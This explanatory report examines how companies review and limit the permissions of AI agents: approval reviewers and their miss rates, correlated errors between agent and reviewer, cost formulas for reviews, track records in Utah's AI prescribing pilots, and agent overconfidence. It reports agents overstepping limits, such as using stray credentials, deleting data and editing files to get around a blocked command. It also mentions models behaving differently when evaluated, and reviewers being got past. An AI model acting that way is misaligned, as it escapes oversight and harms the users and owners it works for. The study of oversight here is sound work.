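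In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test set. The 90.3% isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's auto mode caught, because Anthropic used real cases. Adversarial testers have found ways past both companies' reviewers, and neither company claims its reviewer guarantees safety.

### When the request leaves the limits open

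Both reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 system-administration requests with a clear goal but an unclear target or scope. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, more than a third were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checked. Among the 160 it checked, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. When the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly.

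In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through newer versions of three products in November. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

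The reviewers often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's rules allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In those cases, even a perfect reviewer could only have asked the user what was allowed.

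Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. All three reviewers performed better on the same recorded actions when the requests included this sentence.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
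| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with it, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The researchers wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but users will leave things out. Still, an engineer who asks an agent to "speed up the checkout page" could add that it may add an index to the orders table overnight and must leave everything else in the live database alone.

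A more capable reviewer did not make up for an unclear request. With the original requests, replacing Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model raised the number of misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. Replacing Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because the new model refused to perform the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a different set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better reviewers in OpenAI's own tests, which may have contained more of the information needed to decide.

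Yang and colleagues tested several models under a common procedure and found that, once the limits were explicit, letting the reviewer read tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The reduction was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, where only an earlier query shows who owns the job. Hiding tool results, as auto mode does, therefore makes misses more likely for such commands, even though it protects the reviewer from hostile text.

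Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. It rates how well the user authorised an action separately from how risky the action is. In one run with explicit limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible.

### Dangerous or merely wrong

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action:

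- It is overeager: it understands the goal but does more than the user would allow, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- It makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test one.
- Instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect it.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice.

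Honest mistakes are failures of competence, and so, in part, is overeagerness, because the agent can carry out the action but judges badly whether it should. The other two causes have little to do with skill, since an agent that does every step perfectly may still obey a planted instruction. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent seems to have been overeager in using a stray token and honestly mistaken about what the deletion would affect. A reviewer can block such an action without identifying the cause.

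But even the honest mistakes on this list concern how far an action reaches. The reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, and a wrong action may be neither. If the checkout agent writes a patch that rounds prices incorrectly, auto mode lets it through without review because it is an ordinary edit inside the project folder. In Codex the same edit would stay inside the sandbox. Auto mode now blocks changes to production databases by default, so the engineer would have to authorise the index by name. If the engineer named only the table, an index on the wrong column could then pass as easily as one on the right column.

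Catch rates for dangerous commands therefore don't apply to mistakes in general. In the earlier example, the agent got the database change wrong 40% of the time, and the whole job succeeded 58% of the time. If a reviewer caught 89% of those mistakes and someone corrected each one, the job would succeed 92% of the time. If three-quarters of the mistakes looked ordinary and passed, and the reviewer caught 89% of the rest, the job would succeed only 66% of the time.

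Dangerous actions can look ordinary too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`. The agent runs exactly that command and auto mode allows it, but the command also deletes three tables because of code that its text does not reveal. Of 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode and 71.6% without any approval. The researchers ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the result is better evidence about reviewing text than about Anthropic's usual set-up.

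Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A reviewer then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm in those tasks to 7.8% and blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. A reviewer that had to predict the effects instead of observing them kept harm similarly low but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

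Caper can undo only what happens inside its own copy, so it suits patches and tests but can't undo sending an email or changing a live database on another server. Its approval still depends on whether the effects fall within the user's request, so a faulty patch that changes only the expected files could pass.

Checking whether work is right requires a different kind of reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained to find bugs. It can search the whole codebase and run programs. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments.

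OpenAI tuned this reviewer to comment less often than a safety reviewer would, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The value of a comment is the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it is at least 29% likely to be correct. If the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to about 3%. A company could reasonably want a reviewer to comment sparingly on a routine patch and much more often on code that handles payments.

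Some users of auto mode already make such distinctions between steps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, draws on interviews with engineers at three customers. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health lets it approve everything except messages to other people. Both exceptions would apply to the riskiest steps of the checkout job. The engineers based them on their judgment of how much harm a mistake would do rather than on measurements of how often the agent makes one.

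### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's weak spots

In auto mode, the agent and its reviewer are both Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps them from swaying its decision, but the reviewer may still approve a bad action because it makes the same factual error as the agent.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

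Using another company's model as the approver may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Approval by a second model does help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own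 family.

These studies mostly tested older models on quiz questions, puzzles and forecasts. Judging whether a command is dangerous is a different task, and a model might detect a mistake in another agent's command even if it would make the same mistake itself. The closest evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's bug-finding reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes the code. The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. It may miss the same kinds of mistakes that Codex makes, or Codex's bugs may be harder for anyone to find.

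Shared blind spots could let many more mistakes through, as an invented example shows. Suppose the checkout agent gets the database change wrong 40% of the time, and its reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes that other models and people make. If the reviewer did equally well on the agent's mistakes, 8% of changes would be wrong but approved. But if half of the agent's mistakes came from a false belief that the reviewer shares, the reviewer would miss all of those and catch 80% of the rest, so 24% of changes would be wrong but approved. A company that tested the reviewer only on bugs written by people would measure a catch rate of 80%, when the rate for its own agent's mistakes would be 40%.

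## Permissions that depend on measured reliability

Capability-conditioned permission depends on the agent's record at each kind of step, unlike roles, task scopes and blanket approval. A company using it has to decide how good a record is good enough, which depends on how much damage a mistake would do as well as how often the agent makes one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the agent's reliability at a step, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without a review, the company can expect to lose (1 − p)·L each time the agent does the step. Suppose a reviewer, either a person or a second model, costs c per review and catches a share d of the errors. The reviewer also rejects good work at a rate f, and each wrong rejection costs r in delay and rework. The expected cost with a review is then c + (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L + p·f·r. This is less than (1 − p)·L, so the review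 pays for itself, when

(1 − p)·d·L > c + p·f·r

The left side is the loss that the review prevents. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the cost of false alarms. If fixing a caught error also costs money, the company should subtract that amount from L, because the formula leaves it out.

Suppose a larger shop gives the checkout job to a better agent than in the earlier examples. An engineer's review costs $20, catches 75% of errors, and wrongly rejects 10% of good work at a cost of $30 each time. The 75% is close to the catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with their most informative prompt, but the other numbers are invented.

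| Step | Reliability | Loss from an uncaught error | Loss the review prevents | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | 0.99 | $0 | $0 | $22.97 |
| Write a patch | 0.80 | $500 | $75 | $22.40 |
| Run tests | 0.98 | $50 | $0.75 | $22.94 |
| Change the production database | 0.90 | $50,000 | $3,750 | $22.70 |
| Send customers a notice | 0.95 | $2,000 | $75 | $22.85 |

The agent gets patches wrong twice as often as database changes, but reviewing a database change prevents 50 times as much loss. If the shop ranked the steps by reliability alone, its engineer would review the patch first. Reviewing the patch prevents as much loss as reviewing the notice, because the agent gets patches wrong four times as often as notices, but each error causes a quarter of the loss.

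The loss for reading logs is zero because reading doesn't damage anything. A wrong diagnosis can still waste the work that follows, but at 99% reliability that mistake would have to cost more than about $3,000 for a review to be worth paying for.

These results depend heavily on the catch rate. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did, reviewing either the patch or the notice would prevent $13.60 of loss but cost more than $22. Only reviewing the database change would still save more than it cost. With an automated reviewer, cost matters more than the catch rate. If each review cost ten cents and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, the rate Anthropic measured on ordinary tool calls, reviewing the test run would cost about 22 cents. A reviewer that caught only half of the bad test runs would still prevent 50 cents of loss.

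A review can pay for itself even on a step that the agent should not be doing. With the engineer's review, the database change still has an expected cost of $20 + 0.10 × 0.25 × $50,000 + $2.70, or about $1,273. If an engineer with 99% reliability made the change instead, using $200 worth of time, the expected cost would be $700. The agent would have to be about 95% reliable before using it with a review became cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues also say that the cost of monitoring an agent on high-consequence tasks may make a person the better value.

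### How an agent earns autonomy

The formula also gives the reliability above which the shop can stop reviewing a step, (d·L − c)/(d·L + f·r). For the engineer's reviews, this threshold is 93.9% for patches, 98.5% for notices and 99.94% for database changes. The shop can't observe p directly, so it has to decide how many successes in its record of past attempts are enough to stop reviewing a step.

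Utah is building such a record for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot, ending in October 2027, in which the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

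If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n. After 100 cases without an error, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500, the bound falls to 0.6%. A single error in 500 cases would raise it to about 0.9%, so one mistake that did little harm does not necessarily justify withdrawing an agent's autonomy.

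Clinicians will probably disagree with some recommendations in the pilot. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in the first 100 cases would be under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 9%. Two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams, so someone has to decide which disagreements count as errors.

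The value of a clean record also depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If they notice half, 100 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as 6%. If they notice 13.6%, that bound rises to about 22%. A company that gives its agent more permissions because staff approved everything may be relying on a measure of how readily staff approve things, rather than of the agent's reliability.

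Only the approvals for the first 100 patients can stop a wrong prescription from reaching anyone. In November, Utah published a draft law for clinical AI that counts a review as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Later reviews still add to the record and may limit reversible harm. A physician who spots an unsuitable cream the next day can tell the patient to stop using it, but a shop that has sent a false notice can only send a correction. The pilot also limits the possible harm by excluding oral drugs and severe acne.

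An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, follows the same pattern with larger numbers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes. Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the pilot.

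The Doctronic agreement lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but its description of the stages sets no minimum score for advancing. The system moves to the next stage when it has handled enough patients. This limits how many people an untested system can affect, but autonomy would depend on performance only if advancing required a minimum score.

An agent can also reach a pass mark by luck if it is allowed to keep trying. Suppose the shop requires 100 correct notices in a row and restarts the count after each error. An agent that is 97% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing on its first 100 notices, but if it keeps trying, it will eventually pass, after about 670 notices on average. The shop should judge the whole record, including the failures before the streak.

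Monthly samples may be slow to reveal a decline. If the shop's agent sent 200 notices a month and someone read 10% of them, that person would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month after the error rate rose to 5%. If they read only 5% of the notices, the chance would be 40%.

### The costliest steps need the longest records

The shop would need 48 patches without an error to be 95% confident that it could safely stop reviewing patches. It would need 195 error-free notices to stop reviewing notices, and about 4,900 error-free database changes to stop reviewing those. At one database change a week, that would take 94 years.

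A less strict standard doesn't help much. If the shop starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its best estimate of the rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). That estimate would fall below the threshold for database changes after about 1,630 trials, or 31 years. An agent therefore needs the longest record for the steps where mistakes do the most damage, and it may do those steps too rarely to build one.

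Reducing the loss an agent can cause is often easier than proving that the agent is reliable, and a narrower permission reduces the evidence the agent needs before it can work alone. If the shop allowed the agent only to add an index, the worst it could do would be to block purchases, at a cost of $2,000. The database change would then need the same 195 clean trials as the notice. At one trial a week, that would take less than four years.

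The shop could also run trials faster on a copy of the database, perhaps hundreds in a day. The results would apply to the live database only to the extent that the copy resembles it.

### Evidence that no longer applies

Shajari's proposal, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, addresses this problem by letting evidence support an agent's authority only while it is both valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is still sound, and applicable if current conditions match those under which it was collected. If the shop tested its agent on tables with up to a million rows, the results remain valid when the orders table reaches 50 million rows, but they no longer apply to that table.

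Valid, applicable evidence supports claims about the agent, such as "this agent can index the orders table without blocking purchases". The owner's policy then determines how much authority each claim justifies, up to a ceiling the owner sets separately. The shop could use the review formula as part of that policy. In Shajari's view, test results and warning signals can inform the decision about authority but should not determine it.

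Authority in this scheme can shrink as well as grow. When a market disruption invalidates the assumptions behind a trading agent's tests, the system might reduce the size of its trades, require a person's approval, or limit the agent to recommendations. New evidence can restore the lost authority. Authority also has several dimensions, such as resources, spending limits and autonomy, and one set of permissions counts as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any of them. If a change widens an agent's authority over patches but narrows its authority over databases, neither the old permissions nor the new ones are narrower overall.

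Some actions may already be waiting to run when an agent's authority shrinks. Shajari gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system authorises an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software that sends orders to the market rejects it because it carries the old number. To trade, the agent needs a new authorisation under the lower limit.

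Nobody edited a policy or withdrew an approval in this example, so a system that responded only to such changes would have sent the order. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check detects an expired approval if someone has recorded the facts the approval depended on. The epoch invalidates every earlier authorisation whenever the agent's overall authority changes.

Shajari tested a prototype with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The agent lost authority when its evidence stopped applying and regained it afterwards. Irrelevant changes did not affect its authority, and a local gateway blocked outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the mechanism can work as designed in one domain, but not that it would reduce real trading losses or suit other kinds of work. The mechanism also depends on detecting the relevant changes. If nobody monitors the size of the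 orders table, the shop's agent will keep its authority even after the old test results stop applying.

### Oversight that follows risk

Tomašev and colleagues' framework makes oversight depend on the task as well as the agent. They draw on contingency theory, a branch of management research which holds that no single way of organising work is always best. Fixed checks may be enough when conditions are stable, but when conditions are uncertain, people need to step in as problems arise, because nobody can choose all the checkpoints in advance.

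Tomašev and colleagues list several task properties that correspond to terms in the review formula. Critical and irreversible tasks have a high L, and Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority for the irreversible ones. Easily verified tasks have a high d and a low c.

The owner's trust should also match the agent's actual ability, which Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibration. They warn that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error, and that models tend to be overconfident. A record of the agent's results on each kind of step is a better basis for trust than its latest failure or how confident it sounds.

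Risk can also increase as agents delegate to one another. An agent will usually carry out any request that doesn't clearly break a rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents before anyone questions it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context, or to ask a person about them. Without that check, a subagent in the checkout job that has never failed to send a notice would also send a false one if told to.

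### The delegation contract

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract" for workflows in which an agent's competence is uneven. The contract is an internal record of what the agent may do in one workflow, not a legal agreement. It states which actions are allowed or prohibited, what evidence the agent needs before acting, when it must stop, who is accountable, and what would trigger a new review.

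The contract assigns the agent one of three levels of autonomy:

- Advisory: the agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts.
- Conditional automation: the agent takes narrowly defined actions if specified checks pass.
- Delegated execution: the agent completes a class of routine actions without prior approval, within limits and under monitoring.

In Holmström's example, an agent helps answer customers' questions about bills. At the advisory level, it drafts replies. Under conditional automation, it can send a standard message about an invoice's status, but only if it finds the matching ledger entry, uses approved wording and sees no warning sign such as a mention of hardship or fraud. It can never waive a fee. These actions may all take place on the same screen, which makes it easy to forget that they need different permissions.

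Holmström treats every increase in an agent's autonomy as a new decision that needs evidence from the workflow in question. Otherwise the agent's authority can grow by accident. If an agent drafts replies to customers in a window with a "send" button, and managers reward staff for answering quickly, people may start sending drafts unread. The agent's official level would still be advisory, but in practice it would be writing to customers unsupervised.

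The accountable manager owns the contract, technical staff supply evidence of reliability, and risk or legal staff review the terms. A senior manager approves the level of autonomy before the agent can change records or contact people outside the organisation. Holmström considers this unnecessary for brainstorming or one-off drafting, and not enough on its own for regulated or irreversible actions.

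The template has a field for the performance threshold but leaves the number to the organisation, which could use the review formula to set it. Holmström has not tested the contract in a trial. For the checkout job, the shop might let the agent run tests under delegated execution but keep it at the advisory level for database changes until a mistake there would cause a much smaller loss.

### What counts as one kind of step

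All of these schemes require the owner to sort steps into types, and a type can combine easy cases with hard ones. Suppose 98% of the shop's notices announce routine maintenance, and the agent gets 99.9% of those right. The other 2% explain payment failures, and it gets only 40% of those right. Its overall reliability is 98.7%, just above the 98.5% at which the shop would stop reviewing notices. But reviewing a payment notice costs about $21 and would prevent an average loss of 0.60 × 0.75 × $2,000 = $900.

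The Doctronic pilot has a similar problem. It covers 192 medications, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, so the first 250 patients average 1.3 per medication. Physicians would have to review 48,000 patients to reach 250 for each medication. The agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, whereas JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

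A separate count for each class would be an improvement, but the classes are broad. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, an anticoagulant for people at risk of blood clots. It also puts paracetamol under "Inflammation/Pain" with albuterol, which treats asthma. A system could therefore be allowed to renew asthma drugs largely because of its record with painkillers.

Narrower types separate easy cases from hard ones but leave fewer trials for each. An owner can partly make up for the lost trials by letting similar types share some evidence. This assumes that an agent that handles one cholesterol drug well will probably handle another well, which may not hold for an agent with jagged competence.

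Another approach, based on Holmström's billing agent, is for the owner to define the easy type by conditions that software can check and send everything else to a person. The owner then doesn't have to list every hard case. For example, the shop could let its agent work alone only between 2 and 4 a.m., and only to add a non-blocking index to a table with fewer than a million rows. Holmström also recommends tracking how often seemingly routine cases turn out to be exceptions, because frequent exceptions mean the type is too broad.

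The Nolla Health pilot similarly covers a narrow type of task. Its system chooses only from preapproved treatments, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its filed proposal. A good record with acne creams therefore doesn't entitle the system to prescribe anything else.

### When the model changes

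An agent's record with one model may be a poor guide to its performance with a replacement. Holmström would review the contract after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its data. Under Shajari's scheme, a changed agent does not keep its authority just because its name and credentials are the same.

Applied strictly, this rule could prevent an agent from ever earning autonomy. If the shop sends two notices a week and changes models every three months, each model will send 26 notices, far short of the 195 it needs. Some agents also change between model updates by rewriting their own instructions or storing memories. If every stored memory reset the record, an agent that learned from experience would never build a long enough record to qualify.

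Shajari proposes recording which evidence depends on which parts of the system, so that a change triggers reassessment only of the evidence it could affect. For example, replacing the mail tool would require reassessing the agent's record with notices but not its record with patches. This is less useful when the model changes, because every step depends on the model.

The shop can also save old cases and have the new model repeat them. The model might finish 195 past notices in an hour, but having someone grade them at $20 each would cost $3,900. Reviewing all 26 live notices over the same three months would cost only $520, so the shop should keep the review for a step this rare. Measured reliability is more useful for steps that are frequent or that software can grade cheaply. Patches may meet both conditions if the tests are good.

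### Competence and restraint

Even a perfect success rate doesn't show that an agent stays within what its user asked for. Suppose the checkout agent adds the right index without blocking any orders, but uses an administrator's password it found in an unrelated file. If the shop scores only the result, this counts as a success and brings the agent closer to working unsupervised.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of reliability. An agent counts as reliable only if every action on the way to the result was permitted, including reading data, spending money and giving work to other agents. The agent with the administrator's password failed by this definition. Finding one route to the goal is enough to show that an agent is capable, but the owner has to check the whole route it took to show that it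 is reliable in this sense.

Their system also enforces the limits while the agent works. It permits an action only if the action meets several conditions, such as those on the user's role, the agent's permissions, the sensitivity of the data and any required approval. When one agent calls another, the second cannot have looser restrictions than the first. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of the actions that broke a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. An owner could use the same log to score restraint separately for each kind of step, if someone has written down the limits.

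An agent that stays within its limits on ordinary jobs, even a thousand of them, may not do so when something goes wrong. Yang, Bu and colleagues found that agents became more likely to choose over-privileged tools after temporary errors. A shop that wants to know whether its agent stays within limits should therefore deliberately cause errors in some trials, for example by cutting off the database connection while the agent can access an administrator's password.

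The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models adjusted their performance on tests. A record from when a person approved every action could therefore overstate how reliable the agent will be afterwards. If the shop picks cases for later review at random, without any sign to the agent, it is harder for the agent to behave well only when checked. This suits patches, which the shop can revert if a review finds a problem. A later review may come too late for a database change that could destroy orders, so the shop would still need to withhold that permission or check the command before it runs.

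## Using the agent's own confidence to decide when to ask

The online shop makes one database change a week, so it would take decades to gather enough evidence to stop reviewing those changes. If the agent could tell which steps it was likely to get wrong, the shop wouldn't need a table of past results. The agent would work alone until its confidence dropped, then hand that step to a person. It might also distinguish an unusual database change from a routine one, which the shop couldn't do using an overall success rate for database changes.

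*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an agent should hand a step to a person. Let p be the agent's chance of getting the step right, c the cost of a person's help and L the cost of an error. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L, so the agent should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/L. If the engineer's help costs $20, the shop's agent should ask below 96% for a patch, 99% for a customer notice and 99.96% for a database change. These thresholds are slightly higher than those in the review formula because this rule assumes the person never makes a mistake.

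The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If an agent overstates its chances by 20 percentage points and asks below 96%, it asks only when its actual chance of success is below 76%. Very high thresholds are also hard to apply because agents often report confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Only a report of 100 would pass the threshold for database changes, and the agent would have to be right at least 2,499 of every 2,500 times it reported 100.

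### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is how often, when one success is paired with one failure, the agent gave the success higher confidence. Researchers usually call this share AUROC and count ties as half, so random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Suppose two agents each write ten patches, of which six are good.

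| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six good patches | 60% | 98% |
| Confidence in the four faulty patches | 60% | 92% |
| Patches it asks about if the threshold is 90% | All ten | None |
| Patches it asks about if the threshold is 95% | All ten | The four faulty ones |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so no threshold will make it ask about the right patches. Agent B is overconfident by about 36 points on average but has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 95% makes it ask about exactly the patches that need help. The shop could find that threshold only by checking some of Agent B's past patches. Using even a good signal requires some record of outcomes, though perhaps a shorter one than estimating a separate success rate for every kind of step would require.

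A model can also look calibrated overall because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' beliefs about their own accuracy from how often they escalated decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on spotting toxic comments. An agent's calibration may vary within a task as much as its competence does, so a company would have to check calibration for each kind of step.

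### Estimates before, during and after a run

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it judged whether the finished patch was correct. In a variant of this last stage, it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

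| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

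Every model was overconfident at all three of these points. Estimates made before the run distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, despite using less information, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first estimate of success was 45% because the agent wasn't sure of the exact name the setting needed. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

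The instruction to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the three, at slightly more than twice the cost of an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so it did not help an owner choose which patches to check. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated that model's ordinary estimates almost perfectly with a formula fitted to the results, but such a formula does not change the ranking of the patches. For the other two models, confidence fell further on bad patches than on good ones, but again the difference could be due to chance.

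Doubts that arose during a run were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly further on runs that succeeded than on those that failed. A company that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted a lot of good work.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on easier coding tasks. They asked the working agent itself for an estimate after each tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The two studies differ in the tasks, the models and who made the estimate, so they don't show how any particular agent's confidence will move. In both, though, whether confidence rose or fell was a poor guide to the outcome.

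Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates of success. They offered each model a series of coding contracts, which it could accept or decline. The model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it failed. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, learned to decline more after seeing their own failures. They became only slightly better at predicting which contracts they would fail, so most of their extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts overall.

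Newer models are still overconfident, though some are less so. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their predictions by less than their success rates fell.

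### Why early confidence did not predict failure

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' confidence through much longer runs. They tested each of five models on three sets of research questions. Two sets require persistent web searching, and the third contains expert-level academic questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls per question.

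At each tool call, the agent reported its confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also calculated four measures from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, on the theory that an uncertain model spreads its probability over more alternatives. For two of the models, they also compared answers across eight attempts at the same question, but this comparison is possible only after all eight have finished.

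Stated confidence at the end of the run was the best signal overall, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals in a statistical model did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and its confidence falls from 70% to 55%. When it combines the clues in one search, it finds the right man and its confidence rises to 95%. The early figures applied to searches that the agent later abandoned, so they had little to do with the final answer.

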